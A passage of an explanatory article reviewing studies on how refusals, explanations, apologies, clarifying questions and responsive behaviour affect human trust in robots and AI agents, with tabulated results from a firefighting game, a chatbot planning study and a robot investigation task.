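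Halfway through the game, the player called the robot to a shared task and it didn't come. It was helping another character leave the building, out of the player's sight. Nineteen players got only the message "I'm busy." The other 19 learned that it couldn't come yet because it had to help someone evacuate first. In both versions the robot returned after 30 seconds, and the rest of the game was the same.

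Players rated their current trust in the robot from 1 to 10 at nine points in the game, which lasted about 20 minutes. Trust was fairly stable across the first four ratings. The table shows the average ratings around the refusal and at the end.

| When players rated their trust | "I'm busy" | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Before the refusal | 8.11 | 7.95 |
| Just after the refusal | 4.26 | 4.74 |
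| End of the game | 6.21 | 7.89 |

Players received the explanation at the moment of the refusal, but it did little to prevent the initial fall in trust. Players who had heard only "I'm busy" later regained about half of the trust they had lost, while those who had heard the reason regained nearly all of it. Measuring trust only just after the refusal would have shown almost no benefit from explaining.

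The recovery in the "I'm busy" group suggests that good work can restore some trust without an explanation. But "I'm busy" is curt, and a polite message without a reason might have done better, so the experiment can't separate the effect of giving a reason from the effect of being polite.

A 20-question trust survey given before and after the game provides weaker support for explanations. Scores fell by 6.35 points in the "I'm busy" group and 5.79 points in the explanation group. Webb and colleagues emphasise that only the first fall was statistically significant, but the two falls differ by about half a point. Ratings of the robot's integrity and teamwork rose in the explanation group and fell in the other. The study measured trust, not reliance, because players had to use the robot for some fires whether or not they trusted it.

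An agent that declines an order, unlike one that misreads it, has understood what the user wants. A player will doubt the agent's ability to follow directions if it puts the pool on the wrong side, but may doubt its willingness to help if it refuses to dig. *Trust violations due to error or choice* (2025) found that trust was harder to repair after a choice than after an error. Explaining an error restored people's view of the partner's ability, benevolence and integrity, while explaining a choice restored only their view of its ability.

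That seems to conflict with the higher integrity ratings in the firefighting game, possibly because the robot there had chosen to rescue someone, a goal the player presumably shared. An agent that declined a request so it could keep decorating its own house might not regain trust as easily.

Explanations also serve different purposes after a misreading and after a correct refusal. If the agent says "I took 'in front of' to mean the side facing you," the player can learn how to word the next order, which may prevent another error. An agent that says "There is no cat in this room" is explaining a correct refusal and has no error to repair.

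### Being asked makes people check less

Preventing the next misreading, for example by asking a clarifying question, should be better than apologising for it. But Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Is That Clear?* that such questions can also change how carefully people inspect the result. They gave 180 people everyday decisions to make with a chatbot, such as choosing an apartment or arranging a group dinner. The chatbot asked half of them two questions about their preferences before answering, and answered the other half straight away.

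The researchers assembled three replies for each participant from prepared paragraphs. One reply was correct, and the other two each broke one stated requirement. In one scenario, the user needed a smart lock installed within a week. The chatbot asked whether they wanted to install it themselves, and a flawed reply matched their choice but gave a two-week timeline. Participants could accept a reply unchanged or ask for changes.

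| Measure | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction, out of 7 | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Felt the chatbot understood their needs, out of 7 | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Felt a need to double-check, out of 7 | 5.7 | 5.1 |
| Average time reading a reply | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct replies accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Flawed replies accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

People who had answered questions were more satisfied and checked less, but they also accepted more flawed replies. All of these differences were statistically significant. This group named the planted error in 30% of flawed replies, compared with 38% in the other group, though that difference could be due to chance.

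The groups did not differ significantly on the three questions about trust in the chatbot. But people who had answered the chatbot's questions agreed, on average, that being asked had made them trust the final response more (5.3 out of 7).

Both results can be true, because the three general questions were about the assistant and the later one was about a particular response. A player may think no better of an agent in general but feel surer about this pool because the agent asked where to put it. Zheng and colleagues favour this kind of explanation, in which the exchange makes the task seem settled without changing people's view of the assistant.

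The later question is also weaker evidence because people had to judge the effect after using only one version of the chatbot. They may have agreed because the idea sounded reasonable. The comparison between groups avoids that problem, although it could have missed a small difference in trust.

People's behavior matters more than the trust or satisfaction they reported. They relied more on the replies, even though their general trust had not measurably changed. A developer who tracked only trust scores would miss this increase in reliance, and one who tracked only satisfaction would think the questions had been a complete success.

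### Is less checking a good thing?

Checking takes time, so doing less of it is an improvement if there is less to find. The questions allowed the chatbot to match people's preferences, so there was less to find in that respect, and the share of replies for which people requested a change of preference fell from 19% to 11%. But the study was designed so that the number of broken requirements was the same in both groups.

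People who had answered questions were also no better at telling good replies from bad ones. They accepted more of both, and the gap between the shares of correct and flawed replies they accepted was 24 percentage points, compared with 22 in the other group.

Whether that is worthwhile depends on how common and how costly errors are. Adding reading time to the time spent on the evaluation page, people who had answered questions spent about 46 seconds less on each reply. If answering the two questions took 16 seconds, the net saving was 30 seconds. The chance of accepting a flawed reply rose by 13 points. If a share $q$ of replies are flawed and accepting one costs $L$ seconds, less checking saves time overall only when

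$$0.13\,q\,L < 30.$$

In the experiment, two thirds of replies were flawed, so checking less would save time overall only if each accepted error wasted less than about six minutes. If one reply in 20 were flawed, the limit would be about 77 minutes. This assumes people would behave the same way with a more accurate assistant, which the study did not test.

People who had answered the chatbot's questions missed errors more often when the broken requirement concerned a topic it had asked about. In those cases, 60% accepted the reply, compared with 43% when the requirement concerned another topic. They named the error in 23% of cases when the chatbot had asked about the topic and 37% when it had not.

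Something similar could happen with the pool. The agent asks which side of the house the player wants, the player chooses the side with the front door, and the agent digs there, through the flower bed it had been told to keep. The player sees the pool on the chosen side and may not check anything else.

Zheng and colleagues can't say whether people checked less because of the questions themselves or because the paragraphs matched their answers. Either way, they suggest that software should take more care in checking the parts of a reply that it has asked about, since users are likely to check them less. The choices were also hypothetical, and a player might inspect a pool in a world they treasure more closely than a stranger's plan for a smart lock.

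### Responding while things go wrong

An agent can also try to maintain trust during a difficult task instead of repairing it afterwards. In *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration*, Heron and Lau (2026) had 29 people work with a small talking robot to solve the disappearance of another robot. First they identified a suspect among 24 faces by asking the robot yes-or-no questions that only it could answer. Then they searched technical logs for the missing robot's location, with the robot's help if they wanted it.

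The robot followed one of two policies. Under the neutral policy, it answered direct questions and briefly checked in after long silences. Under the responsive policy, it also offered encouragement and help when its software inferred that the person was stuck or frustrated. No human operator secretly corrected the robot's mistakes, although operators often do so in such experiments.

Afterwards, participants filled in two trust questionnaires, scored here from 0 to 100. In one, they mainly rated how the interaction had felt, including whether the robot's movements made them uneasy. In the other, they rated the robot's performance, such as how often it was reliable. The main analysis covers the 24 people whose conversations with the robot worked reasonably well.

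| Measure | Neutral policy | Responsive policy |
|---|---|---|
| Trust as experienced | 39 | 67 |
| Trust in performance | 59 | 77 |
| Overall task accuracy | 60% | 66% |

People trusted the responsive robot much more than the neutral one. Both trust differences were statistically significant, but the difference in accuracy was not. With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a real improvement in accuracy. In the part of the task that depended on the robot, 9 of 14 people with the responsive robot found the suspect, compared with 3 of 10 with the neutral one.

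The responsive robot was also more useful, according to the researchers' coding. It gave helpful guidance in 84% of exchanges and unhelpful contributions in 2%, compared with 68% and 8% for the neutral robot. Some of the extra trust may therefore have been deserved, and the experiment can't show how much came from encouragement alone.

Heron and Lau's main analysis left out five sessions in which speech recognition had failed in more than 60% of exchanges. With these sessions included, the estimated advantage of the responsive policy fell from about 15 points on one scale and 13 on the other to about 7 on both, and could plausibly have been zero. Leaving them out may have exaggerated the benefit, because the policy itself could have affected how well people and the robot communicated. Participants were also not assigned to policies fully at random, since replacements took the places of those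 who didn't turn up.

The failed sessions suggest that a friendly manner can't fully make up for misunderstanding. When a robot can't make out what someone is asking, encouragement doesn't answer the question and gives the person more to listen to. Similarly, an agent that keeps misreading "in front of" probably won't keep a player's trust for long by noticing that the player is frustrated.

### Repairing trust without repairing the agent

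Esterwood and Robert raise an objection to their own line of research. If a robot is no better at a task than before, an effective apology may persuade people to trust it when they shouldn't. They would then check its work less and suffer more from its next mistake. The objection applies strongly to language-model agents, which can write a convincing apology whether or not their behaviour has changed.

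People may also trust a robot too little after an error. According to the University of Michigan School of Information, Esterwood points out that a robot that has learned from its mistake may never get the chance to show it.

The agent's actual reliability determines which argument applies. Suppose a player sees one misplaced pool and concludes that the agent gets 60% of orders right, and an apology then raises that estimate to 80%. The new estimate is closer to the truth if the agent actually gets 90% right, but if it gets 50% right, the apology has tripled the player's error from 10 percentage points to 30.

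The robot in the firefighting game fits the reply. It had a good reason to refuse and returned to work afterwards, so players who thought it was simply ignoring them trusted it too little, and the explanation gave them a relevant fact. The warehouse robot fits the objection better, because it promised to get the right box next time and then made the same mistake three boxes later.

An honest explanation can avoid much of the problem if it is specific. If an agent says that it builds walls reliably but often confuses directions, the player can keep asking it to build walls and specify the side of the house by compass point. Webb and colleagues suggest aiming for "good enough" trust that lets a team continue, rather than a full recovery that risks overtrust.

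Esterwood advises that a robot should master a task before it tries to regain someone's trust. This is sensible for a company deciding when to release an agent, but harder to follow during a game. There, the agent can at least correct the result, ask about the detail it got wrong and save the answer, so that its apology comes with a real change.

### After the first session

Nearly all of this evidence comes from single sessions. The warehouse task with 400 participants took 15 to 25 minutes, the firefighting game took about 20, and the chatbot study took a median of 17. None of these experiments shows whether an apology still works after a month, or whether people who check less after answering questions start checking again after an error causes them a loss.

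Tabatabaei and colleagues cite a few longer studies with fairly encouraging results. In one, people's trust in a small humanoid robot grew over several sessions although its error rate stayed the same. In another, professional dancers came to trust an unpredictable robot as they learned to anticipate its movements. Logistics workers grew to trust an imperfect planning system as they learned what it would suggest and made small adjustments. A Minecraft player might adapt similarly by typing "north of the house" instead of "in front of" it.
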